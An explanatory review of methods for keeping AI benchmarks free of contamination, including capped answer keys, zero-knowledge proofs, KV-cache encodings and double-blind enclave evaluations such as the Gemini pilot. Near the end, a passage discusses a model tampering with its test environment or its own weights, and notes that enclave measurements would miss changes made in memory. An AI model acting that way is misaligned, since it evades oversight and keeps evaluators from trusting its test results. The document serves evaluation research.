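Suppose each question has L correct answers, and the author picks one at random as the answer key. A model that has not learned the key can match it only by chance, even if it solves every problem. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most 1/L, or 50% with two answers and 25% with four. Statisticians call this limit the Bayes accuracy. A model that scores well above it has probably learned the key.

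On a test with 400 items and two correct answers for each, a perfect honest model is marked right on 200 items on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. A model that gets 260 right (65%) is six standard deviations above the 50% cap. A perfect honest model has about a one in a billion chance of scoring this high, and an honest model that can't solve every item has an even smaller chance. At the usual 5% significance level, about 217 correct answers (54%) would be enough to flag a model.

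Capped scores can still be used to compare models. If wrong solutions never match the key, a model that solves a share *a* of the problems has an expected score of *a*/2, so doubling the score estimates *a*. The formula for multiple-choice questions is slightly different because a wrong choice can have the same neighbour as the right one. Ishida and colleagues found that capped scores ranked models in much the same order as the original tests did.

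The estimate is noisier, though. Its standard deviation rises from about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points on GSM8K, and from 0.3 to 1.2 on MMLU. Restoring the original precision would take about six times as many questions on GSM8K and 16 times as many on MMLU. Ishida and colleagues consider the noise small compared with the gaps between successive generations of leading models. That may be true, but people also use benchmarks to compare models of the same generation, and a gap of two or three points on GSM8K would be indistinguishable from noise.

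#### Leaks that stay below the cap

The alarm misses many smaller leaks, because a model that can't solve everything has room to cheat before it reaches the cap. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the items and has memorised a share m of the key, spread evenly over easy and hard items. It gets all the memorised items right, and a/L of the rest. Its expected score is

m + (1 − m) · a/L,

which exceeds the cap of 1/L only if m > (1 − a)/(L − a).

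With a cap of 50%, a model that solves 60% of the items must therefore memorise more than 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, of the key for its expected score to pass the cap. On a 400-item test, it must memorise about 35% to have an even chance of setting off the alarm. The table gives the share of the key at which the expected score reaches the cap.

| Items the model can solve | Cap of 50% | Cap of 25% |
|---|---|---|
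| 20% | 44% | 21% |
| 60% | 29% | 12% |
| 90% | 9% | 3% |

A leak as complete as ERNIE's on OpenBookQA, where the model wrote out 85% of the test, should be detectable at any level of ability. But smaller leaks can greatly inflate a model's estimated ability without being detected. If the model that solves 60% has memorised 28% of the key, its expected capped score is 49.6%, just under the cap. Anyone who doubles this to estimate its real ability will conclude that it solves 99% of the problems, which is nearly 40 points too high.

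A lower cap makes the alarm more sensitive but adds more noise. Ishida and colleagues also propose a check for partial leaks, in which a trusted auditor gets limited access to the true answers. This would help, but it requires a trusted organisation, which the method was meant to avoid.

The method also detects only training on the published answer key. If a developer has someone solve the problems and then trains a model on the true answers, the model scores about 50%, the same as a model that can solve every problem without having seen the answers. For the same reason, capping GSM8K today would not reveal which models learned its original answers years ago.

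#### Experiments with deliberate leaks

Ishida and colleagues tested the alarm by training Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on capped benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. The models' scores rose above the cap and stayed there as training continued. Larger models generally needed fewer passes through the data to exceed it. The results confirm that the alarm catches heavy, deliberate leaks, as calculated, but they don't remove its blind spot.

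In another experiment, the researchers trained models on English versions of GSM8K and MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, and then tested them in English and five other languages. Scores rose in several of the other languages, and the alarm detected some of these leaks, which is an advantage over filters that look for matching text.

They also simulated someone gaming a private leaderboard. They took three models that scored between 39.9% and 41.0% on a capped GSM8K and had a program try many ways of merging their weights. The program saw only the overall score of each merged model, never the answers. It eventually found one that scored 56.5%, significantly above the cap. A server that returns only a total score can therefore still leak information about its answer key. The cap doesn't prevent such leaks, but a score significantly above it can reveal them.

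#### What the randomised key gives away

A randomised key hides less than a hashed key with hard-to-guess answers. Anyone who reads "cow" in the key for the hawk question can narrow the four options to its neighbours, the eagle and the gecko, and then easily choose between them.

Ishida and colleagues gave models the published answer and the randomisation rule, and asked them to recover the original answer. They report that this didn't help in most cases, and helped less when the cap was lower. They also say that an attacker who recovers an answer still can't tell whether it is correct. That last claim is too optimistic for numerical questions. If a developer's own model arrives at 72 and the key lists 73, the solution is very probably right, because few wrong solutions would be off by exactly one. The developer can therefore use the key to confirm a solution, much as they could use a hash.

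### Proving an answer without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In *P⁴Bench* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use such proofs to let a model owner show that an answer is correct without publishing it. They object that a fully private benchmark forces everyone to trust its organiser to choose sound problems, run the test, check the answers and report the scores. P⁴Bench's problems are public, and anyone can verify the proofs.

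The benchmark has two kinds of task. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the model gets a logical formula and has to make it true by setting each variable to true or false. For example, "x or y, and not both" is true if x is true and y is false. In the discrete logarithm problem, the model has to find an exponent. For example, it might need an x for which 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer x = 4 works, since 3⁴ = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. With large enough numbers, no known conventional method can find the exponent in a reasonable time, but checking a proposed answer is quick.

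It may seem impossible to prove that one knows x without revealing it. A classic method, simpler than the one in P⁴Bench, does it as follows:

1. The prover picks a secret random number r from 0 to 15, say 6, and announces the remainder of 3ʳ when divided by 17, which is 15.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the prover reveals r = 6, and the verifier checks that 3⁶ really leaves 15.
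4. If it lands tails, the prover reveals r + x = 10, and the verifier checks that 3¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 15 × 13. Both leave 8.

(The remainders repeat every 16 powers, so the prover subtracts 16 if the sum is 16 or more.) Anyone who could answer both ways would know r and r + x, and therefore x, so someone who doesn't know x can prepare for only one side of the coin and will fail half the time. The chance of passing 40 rounds by luck is less than one in a trillion. The verifier learns nothing about x, because in each round they see only r or r + x, and either alone is a random number.

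P⁴Bench uses zk-SNARKs, which need no back-and-forth between the model owner and the checker. It turns the rule for checking an answer into a list of equations, called a circuit. The model owner then produces a short file proving that they know values that satisfy every equation, and anyone can check the file later. Zhao and colleagues report that their tests separated stronger from weaker models and that making and checking the proofs was practical.

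A zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as the program that defines a correct answer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how bugs in such a program let a false claim pass.

#### Tasks with a public checking rule

The method suits tasks where a short program can recognise a correct answer without having a copy of it. The hawk question isn't one of them, because a program can't calculate that hawks eat geckos. An author could publish a hash of the answer and ask for a proof that the model's answer matches it, but an attacker could still find the answer from the hash with four guesses.

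Even small changes to a task can make proofs much harder. To show that a SAT formula has a solution, the prover only needs to know one, but showing that it has none requires a logical argument that rules out every possibility, which can be very long. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) speeds up zero-knowledge proofs that a formula has no solution, which have so far had too much overhead for real-world use.

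Formal mathematics looks more promising. A benchmark could publish theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and model owners could show that they had valid proofs without revealing them. *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, tried this by running an existing Lean checker inside a zero-knowledge system. For the theorem that n + m = m + n, producing the zero-knowledge proof took 957 seconds, whereas checking the ordinary proof took 2.6 milliseconds. Most of the 957 seconds went into a final step whose running time doesn't grow with the theorem, so the total time would not increase in proportion to the length of the proof. The project is still very far from a benchmark of research mathematics.

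SAT and discrete logarithm problems are convenient for testing the method, but they don't need much protection from leakage because a program can generate as many new ones as needed before each test. Hiding answers is more valuable when each problem takes an expert days to write. P⁴Bench is probably best used for the few such problems that also have a simple checking rule.

#### Whether the model found the answer

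A proof that an answer is correct doesn't show that the model found it. The model owner could have used a SAT solver, a conventional program built for these formulas, and submitted its answer as the model's. Discrete logarithms have the same problem, because if the numbers are small enough for a language model to find the exponent by reasoning, an ordinary program can presumably find it too.

To rule this out, the owner would need to prove separately that a particular model produced the answer. The owner would publish a commitment to the model's weights, then prove that running those weights on the question gives the submitted output. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) can do this for whole responses, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Gemma 3, both tiny models. At 86 tokens per minute, proving a response with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would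 take almost four hours.

The costs are falling quickly, however. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 chip. At that speed, the same response would take a little over six minutes. Xia and colleagues warn that the systems they list have different security levels and settings, so the comparison is rough. (A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer, can also vouch for which model ran, but then outsiders have to trust the chip's maker.)

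Some systems save work by checking only random samples of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes one designed for commercial models. At the default settings, it accepts a response even if just under half of the generated tokens break the model's sampling rule. This threshold is meant to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model, which would affect most of a response. It is poorly suited to benchmarks, where the final answer may be only a few tokens after thousands of tokens of reasoning. A model's owner could replace those few tokens with a SAT solver's answer and stay well within the limit.

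Even a complete proof of the computation would not rule out leakage. The owner could solve the public problems with other software, train the model on the solutions, and then truthfully prove that the model produced them. To prevent this, the owner would have to publish the commitment to the weights before seeing the problems. Song's system also doesn't verify the outputs of outside tools, so a model with tool access could call a SAT solver in the middle of its response. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

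### Questions that models can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose the reverse arrangement in their position paper from May 2026, in which the answers are readable and the questions are not. They want authors to publish benchmarks in a "contamination-resistant" form, meaning that a model can do the task in that form, but training on it doesn't improve the model's general performance. They set three requirements:

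- **Irreversibility:** recovering the original text must be practically impossible or too expensive to be worthwhile.
- **Equivalence:** a model must give about the same output as it would for the original text.
- **Interoperability:** evaluators must be able to convert the published form for use with other models.

The method relies on how transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, process a prompt. Each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and stores them in a "KV cache" so that it doesn't have to process the token again. The model needs only this cache and one more set of numbers for the last token to start answering, whereas ordinary training starts from the text itself.

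A benchmark's author would run each question through a widely used "anchor model" and publish the resulting numbers, with the answer in plain text. Evaluators would convert the numbers to suit their own model and let it continue from there. A crawler would collect the numbers and the answers but not the text of the questions. The files would take up about 50 gigabytes per 100,000 tokens for Llama 2 7B, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes.

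This would probably prevent most accidental copying into training data. It protects the questions better than a zip file with a published password, because evaluators would never need to turn them back into text. But the paper reports no experiment showing that models can't learn from the published form, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would stop a determined developer.

A developer can train on the cache directly. If a model can compute the probability of each possible answer from the cache, the developer can adjust the model's weights to make the published answer more probable. Ordinary training software may not support this, but it is mathematically possible.

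An attacker may also be able to recover the text. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss attacks that reverse the calculation of the cache, and note that these work much less well on modern designs. But *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes another attack that applies to any layer. The attacker runs a candidate token through the anchor model and checks whether the result matches the published numbers. After finding the first token, the attacker moves on to the second, so a 50-token question would take at most 5 million checks with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Hashed letters have the same weakness, because the attacker can guess one small piece at a time and confirm each guess.

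Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest keeping the anchor model's weights secret where stronger protection is needed, and having the model's owner encode the questions for benchmark authors. That would block this attack, but evaluators could no longer calculate the conversion themselves, because the method the researchers recommend for the near future requires the weights of both models.

Conversion could also distort the scores. The evidence that it works comes from related tasks, such as joining layers from two different networks, and nobody has shown that it preserves benchmark scores. If a model scored badly, the evaluator would have to find out whether the model or the conversion was at fault, without being able to read the questions. Owners of hosted models normally accept only text, not caches, so evaluators could test these models only with the owners' help.

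The most fundamental problem is that two requirements conflict. The cache must work as well as the question itself, but it must not let anyone recover the question. An evaluator who can let a model continue from the cache can also add a line asking it to repeat the question. If the cache preserves the question well enough for the model to answer it, the model can probably repeat most of it too.

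## Hiding the questions from the model's owner

The owner of a hosted model can see a benchmark's questions even if the benchmark server hides the answer key from the evaluator, and could store the questions and train on them later.

An evaluator with a copy of the weights can keep the questions from the model's owner by running the test offline. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but owners of closed models rarely agree to share their weights, which are expensive to produce and could be stolen or misused. Outside evaluators sometimes get direct access to weights, mostly when they have close ties to the company. But in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a company handed over a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. They want mutual secrecy, in which the owner never sees the questions and the evaluator never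 sees the weights.

### Promises not to keep the questions

The usual solution is a contract in which the model's owner promises not to log the evaluator's prompts or train on them. This is cheap, needs no new software and works for models of any size. It also seems to have worked fairly well. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google, who announced a technical alternative in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such safeguards "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Neither they nor Trask and colleagues give an example of a company breaking such a promise.

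However, an evaluator would have trouble noticing a breach. Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, and outside tests for leakage miss a lot of it. A contract also doesn't prevent mistakes, such as the one that left ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data. Even if the evaluator trusts the owner, readers of the result have to trust the owner too. An owner whose model did well would benefit from being able to show that nobody at the company could have seen the test.

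The case for hiding the questions is strongest for safety tests, because the correct response is usually obvious from the prompt. Anyone who reads a request for instructions to make a nerve agent knows that the model is supposed to refuse, whereas a developer cheating on the hawk question from OpenBookQA needs to know that the answer is the gecko. Hiding the answer key to a safety test therefore doesn't help, since a developer who has the prompts can train the model to refuse those and little else. The prompts may also be sensitive, which is why Isaac and colleagues single out cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

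*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) adds a commercial argument. AI companies write good benchmarks for internal use but don't share them, because the benchmarks give them an advantage or contain customers' data. With mutual secrecy, competitors could test their models on each other's benchmarks, and academics could use them too.

Another option is to give outside evaluators more access to the company. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving such evaluators employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. An evaluator with this access could perhaps check whether test questions had entered the training data, which would make a no-logging promise more believable. But few organisations will get such access, and the companies have to trust them a great deal.

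A contract is probably enough for most routine tests. Mutual secrecy is more worthwhile when the questions are dangerous or expensive to write, when the evaluator wants to reuse them for years, or when people are likely to dispute the result.

### TRUCE and the cost of cryptography

Rajore and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research India, built an open-source platform on which the owners of a model and a private benchmark can agree to an evaluation. It supports five arrangements:

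| Arrangement | Who else sees the questions | Who else sees the weights | Whom or what people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind its owner's interface | The model's owner | Nobody | The model's owner |
| Open model run by the benchmark's owner | Nobody | Everybody | The benchmark's owner |
| Both sent to a third party | The third party | The third party | The third party |
| Secure enclave | Nobody | Nobody | The chip's maker and the software in the enclave |
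| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody | Nobody | The cryptography, and usually that both sides follow the protocol |

Secure multi-party computation lets two sides calculate something together without showing each other their numbers. Suppose the model's owner has the number 7, the evaluator has 5, and they want the sum. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every result. The owner picks a random number, 45, sends it to the evaluator, and keeps 62, since 45 + 62 = 107, which counts as 7. The evaluator picks 81 at random, sends it to the owner, and keeps 24, since 81 + 24 = 105. The owner now adds 62 and 81 and gets 43. The evaluator adds 45 and 24 and gets 69. Together that makes 112, or 12, which is the right answer, although each side has received only a random number from the other. (In this tiny example, each could work out the other's number from the total. A language model's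 answer depends on billions of weights and gives away very little about them.)

Addition is easy, but multiplication requires the two sides to exchange further messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for each token. Rajore and colleagues measured the slowdown with public models and datasets. Llama 2 7B took 0.053 seconds per test item on an ordinary H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, and about 1% longer with the chip in its confidential mode. With multi-party computation it took 12.3 seconds, roughly 230 times as long as on the ordinary H100. At that rate, the full test of 5,153 items would take 17.6 hours instead of less than five minutes, and the two computers would exchange 199 terabytes of data.

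Rajore and colleagues call this "tractable", which is fair for a small model that reads 100 tokens. It seems unworkable today for a model a hundred times larger that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. The fastest versions also assume that both sides run the protocol honestly, and all participants must know the model's architecture. An enclave can hide the architecture as well. Its overhead was small for all the language models except BERT, an old and very small one, which slowed down by 18%.

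A benchmark that nobody else can read may also be of poor quality, so TRUCE includes an audit. The benchmark's owner first publishes a commitment to every item, a cryptographic fingerprint that prevents them from swapping a bad item for a good one once they know which items the auditor has picked. The auditor then picks 100 items at random and reads only those. If at least 5% of the benchmark is faulty, the chance that all 100 are sound is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. An enclave can later check the same commitments to confirm that it is running the benchmark the auditor approved.

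The audit exposes 100 items, which is a lot for a benchmark with only a few hundred. The pass mark is also very strict. If 1.5% of the labels in a large benchmark were wrong, the rate Ni and colleagues found in part of FOLIO, the sample would contain at least one wrong label 78% of the time. In practice, an auditor would have to tolerate a few errors and read more items to get the same assurance.

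### The 2024 pilot

Two organisations first tried an enclave of this kind in 2024, in a trial that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The trial used only public material. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

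An enclave with an H100 on Microsoft's cloud held the model and the data, and OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the exchange. Each side uploaded a made-up version of its asset in the same format, so that a researcher could write and test the evaluation code without access to the real model or data. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and the researcher who had started the evaluation received the result.

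The aim was to find out how much work it takes for two organisations to agree on a computation. Writing and approving it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of waiting for the computer. That apparently doesn't include setting up the servers beforehand. People on the call found the technical detail excessive and wanted something like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

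Because both assets were public, the pilot could not show whether a company would trust an enclave with a model it wanted to protect. The model's architecture was also visible to the other side, which a company might not accept for a real product.

### What the enclave guarantees

An enclave is designed for customers who don't trust the company whose computer they are renting. Without one, that company could read everything in the computer's memory, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

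**Memory encryption** deals with the first problem. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a temporary key, which it deletes when the enclave stops. The chip encrypts everything the enclave puts in memory, and software inside the enclave encrypts what goes to disk. Other programs on the machine, including the cloud company's own, can read only encrypted data.

Preventing the second problem takes a way to prove what is running. This starts with **measurement**. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A common way to record this is a running hash:

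M₁ = H(layer 1), M₂ = H(M₁, layer 2), M₃ = H(M₂, layer 3), and so on.

A change in any layer therefore changes the final value.

**Attestation** proves to an outsider that these measurements are real. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, and anyone can check the signature against the certificate. Two other items in the report prevent tricks:

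- A random number that the user has just sent, which shows that the report is new and not a recording from an earlier, honest run.
- A public key that the enclave generated when it started. The user encrypts data with the help of this key, so the data can be opened only inside the enclave that made the report, and not on another machine that passed the report along.

A measurement is useful only if the user knows what it should be. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and so the same hash. They point out that without reproducible builds, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which software. Users can rebuild the software themselves or rely on someone else who has, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

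The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed source, so users have to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk because the same company signs the report anyway, and because every customer gets the same firmware, so it can't be altered to spy on one of them. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out unintended flaws. The 2024 pilot's account lists several kinds of attack on earlier enclaves, including some that deliberately cause hardware faults and others that infer secrets from side effects of the computation.

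### From one secret to two

So far, this protects one customer from the cloud company, but an evaluation has two customers, who also need protection from each other. Attestation only confirms which software is running in the enclave, so it would not stop software designed to copy the questions to the model's owner.

In the classic version of the problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They can agree on a short public program that takes both amounts, outputs the name of the richer one and deletes everything. They start it in an enclave, check the attestation and then enter their amounts.

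This works because both sides can read the whole program. But in an evaluation, the model's owner may not want to show the code that runs the model, and the evaluator may not want to show the code that scores it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations from public libraries, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network. A program checks this and certifies it to the other side. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere, even without knowing what it computes.

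The whole evaluation goes as follows:

1. The two sides agree to work together, and one of them rents the enclave and starts it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special rights.
2. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
3. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or a fake benchmark for the other to practise on.
4. The owner uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
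5. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side the two agreed on, and shuts down.

Releasing the results, the last step, needs as much care as the earlier ones. Giving the owner a list of questions with the model's responses would reveal the test, even if all the code had followed the rules. The owner also has to make sure that the evaluator's code doesn't output the model's weights as results.

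Apart from protecting against leakage, an enclave could support tests that need more than the model's written answers, such as the probability of every token or the activity inside the network. Code running next to the weights could read these, if the owner approved the code, without giving the evaluator the weights. Outsiders could then run the watermark test of Sander and colleagues on a closed model, for example.

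### The Gemini pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had put a commercial model through such a test in partnership with OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI companies possible, without necessarily doing them all itself.

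The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the small, cheap member of a model family from 2025. Google's description of it as "frontier class" is generous, but unlike GPT-2, it is a commercial product with secret weights. The claim to be the first is limited to models of this kind, since MLCommons had already tested encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave on Google's cloud.

AVERI went first, with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AILuminate* as an industry standard for testing the risks of AI products, with grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Its prompts are designed to get a model to produce harmful material. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, specialised evaluator models normally flag the responses that violate the guidelines.

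For the pilot, the partners used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. Suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within the working groups that develop the benchmark. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The reserve set suited the pilot because it would lose its value the first time anyone sent it to a hosted model through the ordinary interface.

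The test ran on a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Google's software loaded the weights into the enclave and ran the model there. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand and decrypted the prompts and outputs afterwards, and its staff judged the outputs. (A diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows only aggregate results leaving the enclave, but staff could hardly have judged the outputs without receiving them.) Singapore's institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

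According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

Google DeepMind's announcement, OpenMined's account and the joint technical report give neither the scores nor the number of prompts. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can carry out such a test, but readers can't learn from it how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is. It would have been useful to run some public prompts both in the enclave and through Google's normal interface and publish both sets of results. A close match would have suggested that the enclave model behaved like the one customers use.

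Nothing in the procedure checks that the uploaded model is the one customers get. An owner could upload a specially cautious version, and the evaluator, who can't see the weights, couldn't tell. Trask and colleagues open their report with a related problem, in which a company tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this if the evaluator agrees to test all 27. The enclave could hash the weights and include the hash in its results, but somebody would still have to verify that customers get the same weights.

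### Three gaps in the pilot

Trask and colleagues write in their abstract that double-blind evaluations provide "cryptographic guarantees" that the model's owner doesn't get the prompts. They also admit to three departures from the design, each of which left AVERI more dependent on Google.

The most serious problem is that AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. The scheme with blacked-out sections works only if the hidden parts are built from public functions. Gemini's software uses Google's own functions in many places, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering work for this project. As a result, no program could check the code AVERI couldn't see against an approved list. The team told AVERI about this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it. Attestation can show that this code had a certain hash, but not whether it leaked the prompts. AVERI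 had to trust Google on that, as it would have under a contract.

The pilot's attestation also departed from the design, in which each side checks the chip's signature independently. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report, and Google was also the cloud provider and the model's owner. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave's protection as strong as long as the cloud provider and the chip's maker don't collude against the user. A cloud provider usually has no particular interest in its customers' test questions, but here it was the company from which the questions had to be hidden. The 2024 pilot was better in this respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Using another company's cloud would have meant sending Gemini's weights outside Google, even if encrypted, and Google might well have refused.

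The third gap is that outsiders can't reproduce the operating system that runs in the enclave. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get the same hash. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't independently confirm that this version was built from the published code.

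None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. To do so, it would have had to hide a leak in software that carries its name, during a project meant to prove its good faith, for the sake of a small model's safety score. The pilot also made accidental leakage much less likely, because the prompts never passed through the systems that normally log what users send. But it doesn't yet offer much assurance to someone who suspects Google of deliberate cheating, and there is no outside assessment, because all the report's authors work for organisations that took part.

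The first and third gaps look fixable with enough engineering, and Trask and colleagues plan to work on them. The second gap depends partly on who owns the computers. An independent party could take over the verification quite easily, but the largest AI companies will probably want to keep their weights on machines they control.

### People, time and larger models

An enclave needs little extra computing power. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA figure of less than 5% overhead, and Rajore and colleagues measured 1% for Llama 2 7B. Zero-knowledge proofs of what a model computed still need much more computing power.

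The main burden is the time people have to spend. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the bottleneck, although they don't report how many hours either took. In 2024, half an hour was enough for a public model and five rows of data. Reviewing the code of a commercial model must take far longer, and the company's security staff and lawyers will also want to examine it. Much of this work is the same each time, so later evaluations should take less time if the two sides can reuse the approved code. The team hopes that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a browser.

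Standards would help with that. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft and intends to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

Scaling up to the strongest models is harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, but Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. They would need at least 13 chips like the one in the pilot, before counting the memory that the model needs while it runs. The machines would have to encrypt the data they send each other, and users would have to check the attestation of each one. Even with encryption, the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model is built, according to the account of the 2024 pilot, and this risk would give owners a reason to hold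 back.

An enclave protects the questions by letting almost nothing out, but an agent that searches the web has to send out search terms, which may contain much of the question. Testing such an agent would require either putting a copy of the relevant websites inside the enclave or giving the agent no web access at all.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of dangerous agents safer. They write that if a model tampered with its test environment or its own weights, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. That conclusion doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which measures each layer of software as it loads. A model could alter a program already running in memory without changing those measurements, so something else would have to keep checking for changes during the test.

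## Many evaluators, sealed tests and release after use

In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators still had to trust Google, and readers still have to trust everyone involved. Some researchers want test results that people can believe without trusting any single host. One proposal is to have many independent evaluators run the same test and compare their scores. Another is to keep a test secret until every model has taken it, then publish everything so anyone can check the result.

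### How much a score varies between runs

The best-developed version of the first proposal starts from a problem unrelated to leakage, which is that a model's score varies between runs of the same test. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, and changes in hardware or settings can also affect the answers. In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times on a single machine, with small changes to the settings, and compared the standard deviation of those ten scores with the standard deviation among the scores of the top ten models on each benchmark's official leaderboard.

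| Benchmark | Ten runs of one model (average) | Top ten models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 2.71 | 2.28 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 1.68 | 3.08 |

On HumanEval, 1.67 percentage points is a little under three exercises. The 0.91 measures the spread of the top ten scores, and the gap between first place and tenth must be larger. Part of the 1.67 comes from the changes to the settings, so an evaluator who kept them fixed would probably see less variation. Still, one run per model is not enough to rank models this close. LiveCodeBench is the exception, because its top models differ by more than the noise.

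An evaluator can reduce the noise by averaging several runs. To tell two models apart at the usual 95% level, each needs about

n = 2 · 1.96² · σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the models. With σ = 1.67 and a difference of one point, that is 22 runs per model. One patient evaluator could do them all.

### Paying evaluators to agree

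Yang and colleagues want many evaluators to share the work, coordinated through a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly change it. Their system works as follows:

1. Each evaluator deposits some of the system's digital currency. This makes it expensive for one person to join under a hundred names.
2. The system divides the benchmark into overlapping parts of similar difficulty, so that several evaluators receive each question.
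3. The evaluators run the model on their own computers and lock in their scores before seeing anyone else's.
4. The system finds the median score, M, and divides a fixed reward of 100 coins according to how close each evaluator came to it.

An evaluator who reports the score s gets a share of the reward proportional to

w = exp(−(s − M)² / 2σ²),

where σ now depends on how far the scores typically lie from the median. Suppose five evaluators report 83, 84, 85, 86 and 95. The median is 85, and the median distance from it is 1. With σ = 1, they earn 5.8, 25.8, 42.6, 25.8 and 0 coins, so the one who reported 95 gets nothing. When Yang and colleagues simulated the payments, about 3% of evaluators received almost nothing.

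This scheme rewards evaluators for agreeing with each other, whether or not their scores are accurate. An evaluator could skip the work and submit the score the model's developer has advertised, since that is an obvious guess at what everyone else will report. The design also has no way to detect a model that has memorised a benchmark. If ten honest evaluators tested ERNIE on HumanEval, all ten would report a score near 100% and collect their reward. Yang and colleagues present the system as a collective defence against data leakage, but they tested it only on public benchmarks.

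Their main result is that the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of a model falls from 1.67 to 0.28. The detailed HumanEval results for five smaller models show a proportionally smaller fall, from 1.92 to 0.51 on average. However, each "decentralised" score was already the average of ten results. Averaging ten independent results divides the standard deviation by √10, which would reduce 1.92 to 0.61 even in a single laboratory. Most of the improvement therefore comes from averaging.

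Some scores also shifted. Qwen-3-14B averaged 54.7% on LiveCodeBench in the ordinary runs and 43.5% in the decentralised ones. These can't both be good estimates of the same ability, even if the second is stable.

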